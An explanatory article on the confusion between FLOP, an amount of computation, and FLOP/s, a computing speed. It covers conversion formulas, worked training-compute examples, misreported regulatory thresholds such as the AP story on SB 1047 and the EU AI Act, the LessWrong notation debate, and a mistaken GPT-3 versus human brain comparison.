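# FLOP and FLOP/s: mistaking an amount of computation for a computing speed

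## What FLOP and FLOP/s measure, and how to convert between them

FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", measures an amount of computation by counting steps of arithmetic. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine performs them. AI researchers use FLOP mainly for training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and chip makers use FLOP/s for their hardware. The two are related as distance is to speed, so converting between them requires knowing how long the machine ran. A car that has covered 20,000 km could be a fast one or a slow one that spent longer on the road, and its top speed alone isn't enough to work out how far it went last year.

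A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. The computer stores a fixed number of digits and an exponent that places the point, so the same small amount of memory can hold 0.00031 or 310,000,000. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Calculating a × b + c × d takes three operations. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act has a slightly wider definition, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which would also include storing a value. In practice people count much less. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise counting the matrix multiplications and leaving out most of the rest as insignificant.

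Multiplying two matrices, each a table of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes just under 2 × 10^9 FLOP. The product has a million entries, and each needs 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions. The total is the same on a phone and in a data centre, but the time it takes differs. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would in theory need about two millionths of a second.

### One word for both

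The usual abbreviation for the speed is FLOPS, in which the final S stands for "second", but readers took it for a plural. According to the entry *-flop* in Affixes, an online dictionary of word parts, the original ending was "-flops", as in "megaflops", and people now often drop the "s" because they think it marks a plural. TechTarget's *What is floating-point operations per second (FLOPS)?* calls the plural reading incorrect. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* compared writing "FLOPs" for the speed to writing "SMs" for SMS.

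That explains the singular "flop" as a speed, but numerical analysts, the mathematicians who study computer arithmetic, always used "flop" for a count. Cleve Moler and Charles Van Loan used it in a 1978 paper on matrix exponentials. Moler defined it in 1981 as one execution of a line of Fortran code that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, including the work of fetching and storing them. In 1989 the second edition of *Matrix Computations*, the standard textbook by Gene Golub and Van Loan, redefined the flop as a single arithmetic operation, which is today's sense. This textbook tradition of using "flops" for an amount is about as old as the tradition of using it for a speed, since engineers were writing of "megaflops" by the mid-1970s. Dictionaries differ too, with Chambers defining "flop" as an operation and the Oxford English Dictionary defining it as an operation per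 second.

### From speed to amount

Anyone who knows what hardware a developer used, and for how long, can turn the speed into an amount. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, gives the conversion:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same product, written as C = N · L · H · U, for companies that need to know whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

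To convert FLOP/s to FLOP, the training time has to be in seconds, and a day has 86,400 of them. The formula in the annex to the study by Erben and colleagues uses "Training Hours" with "Peak FLOP/s", so a reader who entered hours without converting them would get a total 3,600 times too small. Many papers combine time and chip count into "GPU-days" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip on which most developers train models). Four GPUs running for five days make 20 GPU-days. The amount of computation in a GPU-day depends on the GPU's speed, and Epoch AI compares this to measuring a journey in travel-days, where the distance depends on whether the traveller walked, rode or drove.

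**Peak FLOP/s** is the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy at every tick of its clock. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has 528 units for matrix arithmetic. Each unit can finish 512 multiply-and-add pairs per tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Counting each pair as two operations, the peak is 528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 × 10^9, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This figure applies only to 16-bit numbers, and datasheets list a separate peak for each number format. They sometimes also list a doubled peak that assumes half of the values are zero. Epoch AI considers the doubled figure relevant only to running a finished model.

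**Utilisation** is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. For language models, engineers usually calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens (word fragments) processed each second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the peak speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this requires only the model's design and measured throughput, not access to the physical hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same fraction with "FLOPs per token", an amount, in the numerator and "Peak hardware FLOPS", a speed, in the denominator, so the two units differ only in whether the final "s" is capitalised.

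Utilisation stays well below 1 because arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Memory often cannot deliver numbers as fast as the chip could process them, and memory speeds have grown more slowly than processing speeds. When a job uses many chips, results also have to cross a network. Some calculations cannot start until others have finished. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* roughly estimates the losses at 10–15% for communication in a job on 64 GPUs, and 15–25% for idle time when engineers split a model's layers into four stages, each passing its results to the next.

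Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, varies between training runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs; Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, was trained on four H100s with a combined peak of 3.96 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The chips performed 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP in 59.2 days. At peak speed they would have performed about 2.03 × 10^22, so utilisation was roughly 45%. For much larger language models, the guide by Epoch AI lists published figures including 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Assuming 40% utilisation for GPT-3 would overestimate its compute by 60%.

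A quoted cluster speed can therefore be a peak or an achieved speed, and it helps to know which. Eadline (2023), in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, puzzled over a report that China had 197 exaflops (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s) when the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers together had 5.24. Those rankings use the speed each whole machine has achieved on a demanding benchmark with 64-bit numbers. Eadline thought the Chinese figure was probably the sum of the ratings of many separate machines, perhaps for less precise arithmetic.

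### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The cluster's peak is 10^19 FLOP/s and its achieved speed 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. Multiplying gives

4 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 7.776 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The seconds cancel, and what remains is a plain number of operations. Now halve the chips and double the time, or do the reverse:

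| Chips | Achieved speed | Duration | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 180 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 20,000 | 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 45 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The amount of computation is the same in every row, although the speed varies by a factor of four. The amount can also vary while the speed stays the same. At a constant speed, the 10,000-chip cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in one day and 90 times as much in 90 days. Converting between FLOP and FLOP/s therefore requires knowing the duration.

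Utilisation is usually the least certain number in such an estimate. The same 90 days yield 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 4.7 × 10^25 at 60%. Epoch AI therefore prefers, where it can, to count the operations from the model's design, which doesn't require a speed. For a standard language model, the count is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Each requires about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct it. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP whatever chips the developer used. When Epoch AI applied both methods to a handful of models, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most.

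### The petaflop/s-day

Some authors give training compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and a petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at that speed:

10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

A petaFLOP/s-day is an amount of computation, despite the "/s" in its name. Similarly, a kilowatt is a rate of energy use, and a kilowatt-hour is the amount of energy used at that rate in an hour. Epoch AI spells the unit "petaflops-day" and rounds it up to 10^20 FLOP, which is about 16% too high but close enough for rough work. The spelling is more of a problem, because a reader who takes the "s" for a plural will think the unit is operations multiplied by days, which isn't a meaningful quantity.

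The petaflop/s-day is convenient because it avoids converting days into seconds. In the worked example, each chip has a peak of one petaflop/s, so the total is 10,000 × 0.4 × 90 = 360,000 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100, an older Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 0.125 petaflop/s. At the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes, that is about 94 petaflop/s-days, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

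Even when amounts and speeds are kept separate, the figures can be ambiguous in two ways. The first is how they count a fused multiply-add, a single hardware instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip makers and Epoch AI count it as two operations. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) notes that computer-vision papers count it as one, and so doubles their figures. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) finds no clear consensus in the literature and counts it as one. If the operation count and the peak speed use different conventions, the calculated utilisation is wrong by a factor of two. The second ambiguity is the number format, because a chip's speed depends on it. An H100 reaches nearly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones, but only some 6.7 × 10^13 in ordinary 32-bit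 arithmetic outside its matrix units. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained a model largely with 4-bit numbers and reported 86% utilisation relative to the chip's 16-bit peak. By the same measure, a conventional 16-bit run on that chip comes to about 44%. The chip's 4-bit peak is much higher than its 16-bit peak, so the 86% does not mean that the chip was nearly saturated, and a somewhat faster program could pass 100%. When totalling FLOP, the European Commission and Epoch AI count every operation equally, whatever its format, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform the same FLOP in about half the time.

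## How papers, press reports and policy texts mix up the two

Some mix-ups between FLOP and FLOP/s do more harm than others. Writing "FLOPS" for the number of operations in a neural network is ambiguous, but the context usually makes the meaning clear. A journalist who adds "per second" to a training total makes the statement false, even if the number is right. An analyst who reasons from the wrong unit can reach a wrong conclusion, for instance by comparing GPT-3's training total with the speed of a human brain.

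### Ambiguous spellings in papers and technical writing

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo) reports that many papers, especially in computer vision, use both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for a number of operations. The paper itself uses "FLOPs" for amounts and "FLOPS" for speeds. It needs both to estimate how much energy a network uses to classify one image, which it does by dividing the operations per image by the chip's efficiency in FLOP/s per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so the seconds cancel and the answer is in joules. If an image takes 10^12 FLOP and the chip manages 10^11 FLOP/s per watt, the network uses 10 joules per image.

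Their convention depends on whether one letter is a capital. They broke it in a passage on language models that describes exponential growth in "the GFLOPS of the most cutting-edge models", where GFLOPS means billions of operations per input.

A careful reader can usually tell whether "FLOPS" means a count or a speed. If a table lists the accuracy, parameters and "FLOPS" of several networks, the last column must be a count, because a network has no speed until someone runs it on a chip. Claims about efficiency are harder to interpret. A claim that a new method "improves FLOPS by 30%" could mean that the network does less arithmetic or that the chip does more of it each second.

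Chip makers often use "FLOPs" to mean computing speed. In October 2026 AMD introduced a new measure of GPU performance in *Posts by Ben Sander*. Sander uses "Peak FLOPs" for a chip's theoretical speed and "Max-Achievable FLOPs" for the highest speed it sustains in tests on matrices of various sizes. The new measure, "Typical Attained FLOPs", is the speed over a fixed set of matrix multiplications that AMD selects before testing. Sander calls it "FLOP-weighted", which presumably means that multiplications with more operations count for more. If so, the same summary uses "FLOP" for an amount and "FLOPs", which looks like its plural, for a speed. The meaning is still clear because Sander's opening sentence mentions operations "every second".

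The press is no more consistent. R&D World, a trade magazine, defines "FLOPs" as operations per second. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (December 2026) uses the same spelling for an amount of computation, and explains it correctly. Larger units are used inconsistently too. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines a petaFLOP as a quadrillion operations. IT Brew's *Supercomputers accelerated with petaflops, AI promises to push the technology further* (2025) uses "flop" for the operations and "peta" for a quadrillion of them "per second", although "peta" only means a quadrillion. By Our World in Data's definition, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train used 10 billion petaFLOP. A reader who had learned the word from IT Brew would mistake that amount for the speed of an impossibly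 large computer.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which describes a model of how nations compete over AI, defines both units carefully but still makes a mistake with them. Its supplement separates the amount of computation from the speed, comparing them to a stock and a flow. It uses "petaFLOP" for the amount and "petaFLOPS" for the speed, and correctly converts one petaFLOPS-day into 86,400 petaFLOP. But the same paragraph gives "zettaFLOPS/day" as an example of a speed (a zettaFLOP is 10^21 operations). Since the capital S already stands for "per second", this unit is operations per second per day, which could describe how fast a country is adding computing capacity, but not how fast its computers run. The intended unit may have been zettaFLOP per day, a speed of about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s that a dozen H100 chips could reach in theory, or a zettaFLOPS-day, an amount of 8.64 ×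 10^25 FLOP.

Clancy and Naugle also tabulate "Training Dataset Size (FLOP)", with a median of 1.48 × 10^13 for notable models in 2025. An H100 could perform that many operations in about 15 milliseconds. The figures are almost certainly tokens, since 14.8 trillion tokens is a plausible amount of text for training a large language model. The wrong label doesn't affect their calculation that datasets grew by a factor of 2.11 between 2024 and 2025, because a ratio is the same in any unit. But they also list the median as a baseline for future modelling, next to a median training compute of 4.08 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone using that table to build a simulation might well treat the two numbers as comparable.

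### The Associated Press story

In September 2024 the Associated Press published Matt O'Brien's story *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* O'Brien explained how a California bill and a federal executive order used computation to decide which AI models to cover. The bill was SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the state legislature had just passed and Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. President Biden had signed the executive order in 2023.

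The copies of the story that ABC News and SecurityWeek published say that developers must report a model "trained on 10 to the 26th floating-point operations per second". The next paragraph writes out all 26 zeros and describes the number as calculations "each second". The story also says that the EU's AI Act "also measures floating-point operations per second, or flops", with a threshold ten times lower. All three passages give the right number with the wrong unit, since the order, the bill and the Act all set their model thresholds as a total number of operations.

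The error spread widely. SecurityWeek repeated it in a subheading, and The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the "per second" version on 5 September. KSL, a broadcaster in Utah, shortened the story and cut the comparison with the EU, but kept the phrase "100 septillion calculations each second". A rewritten version in The Northlines describes both American and European rules as measuring AI systems in operations per second.

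Other copies give the US figure correctly. The copy on the website of KTVZ, an Oregon television station, omits "per second" from the sentence about the executive order. Tulane University published an opening that also omits it and replaces "calculations each second" with "calculations to train AI systems on huge troves of data". A television station and a university are unlikely to have made the same correction independently, so AP probably sent out a revised text. The copies at ABC News, SecurityWeek and Tulane carry no correction notice, so readers of the first two would have had no reason to look for another version.

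The mistake is understandable, because the people O'Brien quoted used "flops" to mean an amount, while many definitions of the word end in "per second". The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz spoke of "ten to the 26th flops" as "the size of the model". State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, defended regulating models at over 10^26 "flops". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, called the measure "this flop number" and explained it as numbers that a computer adds or multiplies. Biden's order may have added to the confusion, because it also contained a threshold for computing clusters that was a speed.

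A speed of 10^26 FLOP/s is far beyond any existing machine and would reach the actual threshold of 10^26 FLOP in one second. It would take 100 billion chips running at 10^15 FLOP/s each. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips, about a millionth of that number. The largest site in Clancy and Naugle's table is Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, listed as equivalent to 475,704 H100s. Counting each H100 at 10^15 FLOP/s, about 210,000 such sites would be needed to reach 10^26 FLOP/s. At 700 watts per chip, the 100 billion chips would draw 70 terawatts, roughly 20 times the world's average electricity use.

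Little else in O'Brien's story depends on the unit, though. The story says that no publicly available model met the higher threshold and that some companies had probably started building one that would. That was reasonable for a total of 10^26 operations, but would have been absurd for a speed of 10^26 operations per second. The story gave readers a wrong idea of what the law measured but a fair idea of which companies it might affect.

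### Thresholds in laws and legal summaries

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both units. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", an amount. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations "per second", a speed, if the machines were in a single data centre with fast enough connections. A cluster would need 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each to reach that speed.

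Dividing the model threshold by the cluster threshold gives a time:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days.

A cluster exactly at the limit would therefore have to run at full speed for 11.6 days to produce a model the company had to report. At 40% utilisation, it would take 29 days. The company might have had to report the cluster before training anything on it, because the cluster's speed alone triggered that duty.

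The order described the model threshold as "a quantity of computing power". In physics, power is a rate, and many people use "computing power" to mean a machine's speed. Only the unit that follows, which has no "per second", makes clear that the threshold is an amount of computation. The word "compute" is just as ambiguous. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* notes that authors use it for both the number of operations and the number per second, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it an umbrella term whose meaning depends on context.

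The EU's AI Act sets a threshold only for an amount of computation. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The text that people were quoting in early 2024 included the abbreviation "FLOPs", which Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, used for both the European and the American threshold. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the EU's threshold would catch more companies than regulators expected, since many had already spent over $10 million on a training run. That argument works only if the threshold is an amount, because the cost of using a cluster depends on how long it runs. Websites that linked to Clark's essay quoted the clause with "[FLOPs]" or "(flop)" and lost the superscript, so 10^25 became 1025.

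The final Act, which the EU published in July 2024, doesn't abbreviate the unit. Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation", measured in "floating point operations". The word "cumulative" would rule out a speed even if the abbreviation had stayed, because a developer can add up the operations in successive stages of training, but adding the speeds of those stages gives a meaningless number. AP described the threshold as a speed almost two months after the EU published the final text.

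Companies still have to start from a speed, because chip makers publish speeds. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let them convert peak speed to training compute in the usual way. A cluster with an achieved speed of 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, for example, passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 29 days. Companies can work out that date before training begins, which matters because the Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. The guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

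American states have followed the same approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Developers must count any later fine-tuning, so this is a running total too. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also has a threshold of 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). The bill the legislature passed that June used the term "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples.

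A cluster running at the 10^20 operations per second in Biden's order would reach these thresholds in the following times:

| Training compute | Where it appears | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Executive Order 14110, for biological data; Commission guidelines, for general-purpose models | 17 minutes |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 28 hours |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110; California; New York | 11.6 days |

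Lawyers often put the abbreviation back when they summarise these texts. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the threshold in Article 51 as 10^25 "floating point operations (FLOPs)". Cravath (2026), another law firm, uses the same spelling and makes clear that it means a total. On a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anna Gressel said that regulators were using a term about computing power "that goes by the acronym of FLOPS". She had just been discussing Biden's order, which doesn't contain that acronym. A listener who looked up "FLOPS" could easily conclude that the order's model threshold was a speed.

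Engine's *AI Essentials*, an explainer on technology policy, makes that conclusion more likely. It compares compute to horsepower, the rate at which a horse can do work, and says compute is "measured in FLOPS". This is a fair description of hardware, which is what the explainer means by compute. But a legal limit of 10^26 operations applies to the total amount of computation, so a company with slow computers can cross it by running them for longer. A policymaker who applied the explainer's description to that limit would wrongly think the law restricted how powerful a company's computers could be.

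## The proposal to write "FLOP" for amounts and "FLOP/s" for speeds

Under the proposed convention, writers give amounts of computation in FLOP and speeds in FLOP/s, and never add an "s" for the plural. For example, a training run might take 10^25 FLOP, and a chip might reach 10^15 FLOP/s. This removes the final "s" in "FLOPs", which readers can take for a plural or for "second", and marks speeds with a slash, as in km/h.

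People can read FLOP/s correctly without knowing the convention, but FLOP is a little easier to misread. The Oxford English Dictionary defines "flop" as an operation per second, so someone who looked it up there could still take 10^25 FLOP for a speed. Writing "floating-point operations (FLOP)" at the first mention mostly prevents this.

The slash also makes arithmetic easier to check. The documentation for Epoch AI's database sets out the iGPT-L estimate with a unit on almost every number. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

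2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The days cancel, then the seconds, and FLOP remains. Someone who forgot to multiply by 86,400 seconds per day would end up with FLOP/s multiplied by days, and could spot the mistake from the leftover units. If the speed were written in "FLOPS", the units would show no "per second" to cancel.

### Earlier uses of the notation

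Supercomputing researchers were writing "flop/s" long before anyone argued about it in connection with AI. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, used it in slides for a 1997 conference. The slide of definitions, Netlib's *Terms*, uses "flop/s" for the speed and "Mflop/s" for a million flop/s, but keeps the plural "flops" for the amount. It also has a warning that flops are different from clock cycles. Dongarra counted an addition or multiplication as one flop, a division or square root as four, and a logarithm as eight.

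Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, also dropped the plural "s". It was researching when AI might be able to do what people do, and wanted to know how much computing power would match the human brain. Its *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* gives the brain estimates in FLOP/s and uses FLOP for single tasks. For example, one image-recognition network takes 10^9 FLOP to classify an image. Running it on ten images a second, about the rate at which people recognise them, would take 10^10 FLOP/s. The summary treats the unit as a plural without changing its spelling, as in "FLOP/s are a key input". Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of the report's author, was using the brain estimates to study when training various AI systems would become feasible. That work also needed both units, FLOP/s for running a system and FLOP for training it.

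Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute follows the same convention, with a few lapses. It uses both "petaflops-day" and "PetaFLOP-day", and the second avoids the ambiguous "s" but omits "per second". In the iGPT-L example, it gives the chip's speed as "125 TFLOPS (TFLOP/s)", with the notation from Nvidia's datasheet first and its own in brackets. Anyone who adopts the convention will have to translate like this until chip makers adopt it too.

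### The debate on LessWrong

The LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* proposed the rule to people writing about AI. LessWrong is a forum with many readers who work on AI safety or forecasting. The post was online by October 2022, when another post linked to it. It is three sentences long, and the comments are longer and more interesting.

Most of the objections came from one commenter, who thought that using standard notation such as FLOPS, which newcomers can look up, mattered more than removing a rare ambiguity. The commenter found "FLOP" as a plural "pretty unsatisfying" and thought it unlikely to catch on, for linguistic reasons. The commenter also hadn't seen FLOPS cause much confusion, and guessed that it increased mix-ups between amounts and speeds by 25–50% from a small base. By that guess, if 4 in 100 readers would confuse the two anyway, FLOPS would mislead one or two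 more.

That guess came from personal experience, presumably of people who knew a fair amount about computing, so it is weak evidence about newspaper readers or the journalists who write for them. The argument from standard notation also counts against using "FLOPs" for an amount. The same commenter doubted that this usage was standard, and suggested that futurists should perhaps stop using it.

Another commenter answered the objection about plurals by pointing out that people write 5 m for five metres and 5 V for five volts, without an "s". The first commenter was "probably sold" on the notation for writing, and had noticed that Open Philanthropy already used it, which suggested that it could catch on after all.

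The convention is harder to apply in speech, and the comparison with metres doesn't help much, because people who write "5 m" still say "five metres". Someone who reads "10^25 FLOP" aloud will want to say "flops", which listeners can't distinguish from the speed. One suggestion was to say "floating-point operations" or "floating-point operations per second" in full, or just "operations" and "operations per second". Another commenter asked whether people would pronounce FLOP/s "flops" or "flop per second". If they say "flops", the term will still be ambiguous in podcasts, lectures and interviews.

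When someone asked for an example of real confusion, another participant quoted a chat message that used "flops" for both the brain's speed and GPT-3's training total. The participant was fairly sure which was which, but had asked the message's writer and not got a straight answer. Someone else pointed out that the fastest supercomputer ran at about 10^18 FLOP/s, so GPT-3's 10^23 could not be a speed. This check works only for readers who already know roughly how fast supercomputers are.

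One supporter of the proposal predicted that FLOPS would keep gaining users faster than FLOP/s because most introductory material teaches FLOPS, and suggested editing Wikipedia. The prediction has held up fairly well. FLOP and FLOP/s are now common in AI policy research, but in October 2026 Sander still wrote "Peak FLOPs" for the speed of AMD's chips.

### Lennart Heim's change of notation

Lennart Heim, who studies computing hardware's role in AI policy, adopted the convention gradually. The appendix to Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute*, an earlier series of posts, introduces "FLOP (with its plural FLOPs)" for the amount and "FLOPS or FLOPs/s" for the speed. It also uses "FLOP/s", sometimes in the same sentence as "FLOPs/s". "FLOPs/s" is clear to readers who take the first "s" as a plural, but anyone who reads "FLOPs" as a speed will take it to mean operations per second per second.

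In one passage the appendix says that a forecasting model depends on "FLOPs/s per $", and two sentences later calls the same measure "FLOPs per $", which is a different quantity. A $10,000 chip with a speed of 10^14 FLOP/s provides 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. If it ran at full speed for three years, it would perform about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a number almost 100 million times as large.

In the discussion on LessWrong, Heim still preferred "FLOPs" for amounts and "FLOPS" or "FLOP/s" for speeds, which had been the norm when he worked in computer engineering. In April 2023 he published an essay with the new rule as its title, *FLOP for Quantity, FLOP/s for Performance*. According to a later comment under the LessWrong post, he still accepted "FLOPS" as an alternative for speeds.

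Heim's comment also gives the best reason not to expect too much from a change of spelling. Readers often mistook the training compute figures he had helped publish for a measure of hardware performance. He didn't think the abbreviation was necessarily to blame. Many people didn't understand what the figures measured, so he suggested explaining it and using the words "quantity" and "performance" alongside the units. "Quantity" works well, but "performance" could be misread, since in AI it usually means how well a model does its task.

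In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) apply this advice to American and European law. They define training compute as a total number of operations and warn readers not to confuse it with the number a computer can execute per second. In a footnote, they recommend "FLOP" over "FLOPs" for the amount.

They mostly write "operations" for the thresholds themselves, so that the term still fits if developers move away from floating-point numbers. The EU's final AI Act followed only half of this approach, dropping the abbreviation but keeping "floating point". On a literal reading, a developer who trained a model with integer arithmetic could leave those operations out of the count. Biden's executive order and California's law avoid the problem by naming integer operations too. Heim later had a more direct channel to the EU when he co-wrote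 a study with Erben and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre.

### Comparison with other notations

An H100 running at its 16-bit peak for an hour performs about 3.56 × 10^18 operations. The competing notations give its speed and the amount as follows:

| Notation | Speed | Amount in one hour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP and FLOP/s | 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP | The plural sounds odd without an "s" |
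| Capital S for the speed | 9.89 × 10^14 FLOPS | 3.56 × 10^18 FLOPs | The two sound the same and look almost the same |
| Operations | 9.89 × 10^14 OP/s | 3.56 × 10^18 OP | The kind of arithmetic is unclear |
| Petaflop/s-days | 0.989 petaflop/s | 0.041 petaflop/s-days | The amount looks like a speed |
| Words in full | 989 trillion floating-point operations per second | 3.56 quintillion floating-point operations | Length |

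The main alternative, which engineers still teach, is to write "FLOPs" for amounts and "FLOPS" for speeds. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to measuring training compute, summarizes it as "FLOPs (work) = FLOPS (rate) × time". The two terms sound the same when read aloud. The guide warns that mixing them up causes errors of an order of magnitude, but the errors can be much larger. In its example of an H100 running for an hour, the amount is 3,600 times the speed, and for a 90-day run the factor would be almost 8 million.

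The capital S matches many datasheets and requires little change from people who already write FLOPS, but the distinction is lost in speech and in headings set entirely in capitals. It also depends on writers using it consistently, and *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* adopts the convention but doesn't always follow it. Readers who see "FLOPs" in an unfamiliar text can't tell whether the small "s" is deliberate unless they know the writer follows the convention.

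Using "operations", written OP and OP/s, avoids calling integer arithmetic floating-point. The distinction matters for Epoch AI's database, which records compute in FLOP except for some older models, where it records integer operations. Heim suggested on LessWrong that technical documents might eventually switch to OPs and OP/s and state the number format separately. However, "operation" is vague and could mean almost anything a computer does. Chip makers have also shortened "tera-operations per second" to TOPS, which brings back the ambiguous final S.

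The petaflop/s-day names both a speed and a duration, which is why Heim liked it. A LessWrong commenter proposed "FLOPS-seconds" on the same principle. That unit is correct, but one FLOPS-second equals one FLOP.

People who use the petaflop/s-day often get the details wrong. Heim's appendix defines a petaflop/s, which is a speed, as a number of operations per second "for one day". It also lists GPT-3's training compute as about 3.64 × 10^23 operations, but OpenAI reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The higher figure probably comes from converting OpenAI's total with the rounded value of a petaflop/s-day in Epoch AI's guide. If OpenAI had reported the total in FLOP, nobody would have needed to convert it.

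**Writing the words out** is the only one of these options that works equally well in print and in speech. It suits laws and newspapers, which rarely need the unit more than a few times, but it would be tiresome in a technical paper that uses the unit on every page. It also can't help a writer who has misunderstood the quantity. The Associated Press story used the full phrase "floating-point operations per second" and was wrong, although the full wording made the error easy to spot for anyone who knew what the law measured.

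## What the mix-up does to forecasts about AI

Anyone who mistakes an amount of computation for a speed is usually off by a factor of the number of seconds the machine ran. That factor is about 10^7 for a training run of a few months and about 10^9 for a human life of some 30 years. Errors of this size can reverse a conclusion, as happened in the chat message that a participant quoted in the LessWrong debate.

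### GPT-3 and the human brain

In a message on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, someone asked how much training compute artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) would need. The writer reasoned that the brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that GPT-3's training required about 10^23, or 10 million times more. So the world already seemed to have enough compute for AGI, yet AGI didn't exist.

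The brain figure is a speed and the GPT-3 figure is an amount, so dividing one by the other gives a time:

10^23 FLOP ÷ 10^16 FLOP/s = 10^7 s, or about 116 days.

At 10^16 FLOP/s, a brain would take under four months to perform the computation used to train GPT-3, if that total is rounded to 10^23 FLOP. In 10^9 seconds, a little over 30 years, the brain would perform 10^25 FLOP, about a hundred times as much. OpenAI's unrounded total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP is equivalent to about a year of brain time, or a thirtieth of the 30-year total. The writer thought GPT-3 had used far more computation than a brain, and concluded that something else must be missing. With either figure, it had used far less, so a shortage of compute was still a possible explanation.

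Comparing two speeds also gives a modest ratio. If OpenAI's cluster had trained GPT-3 in 30 days, it would have averaged 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 12 times the brain's speed.

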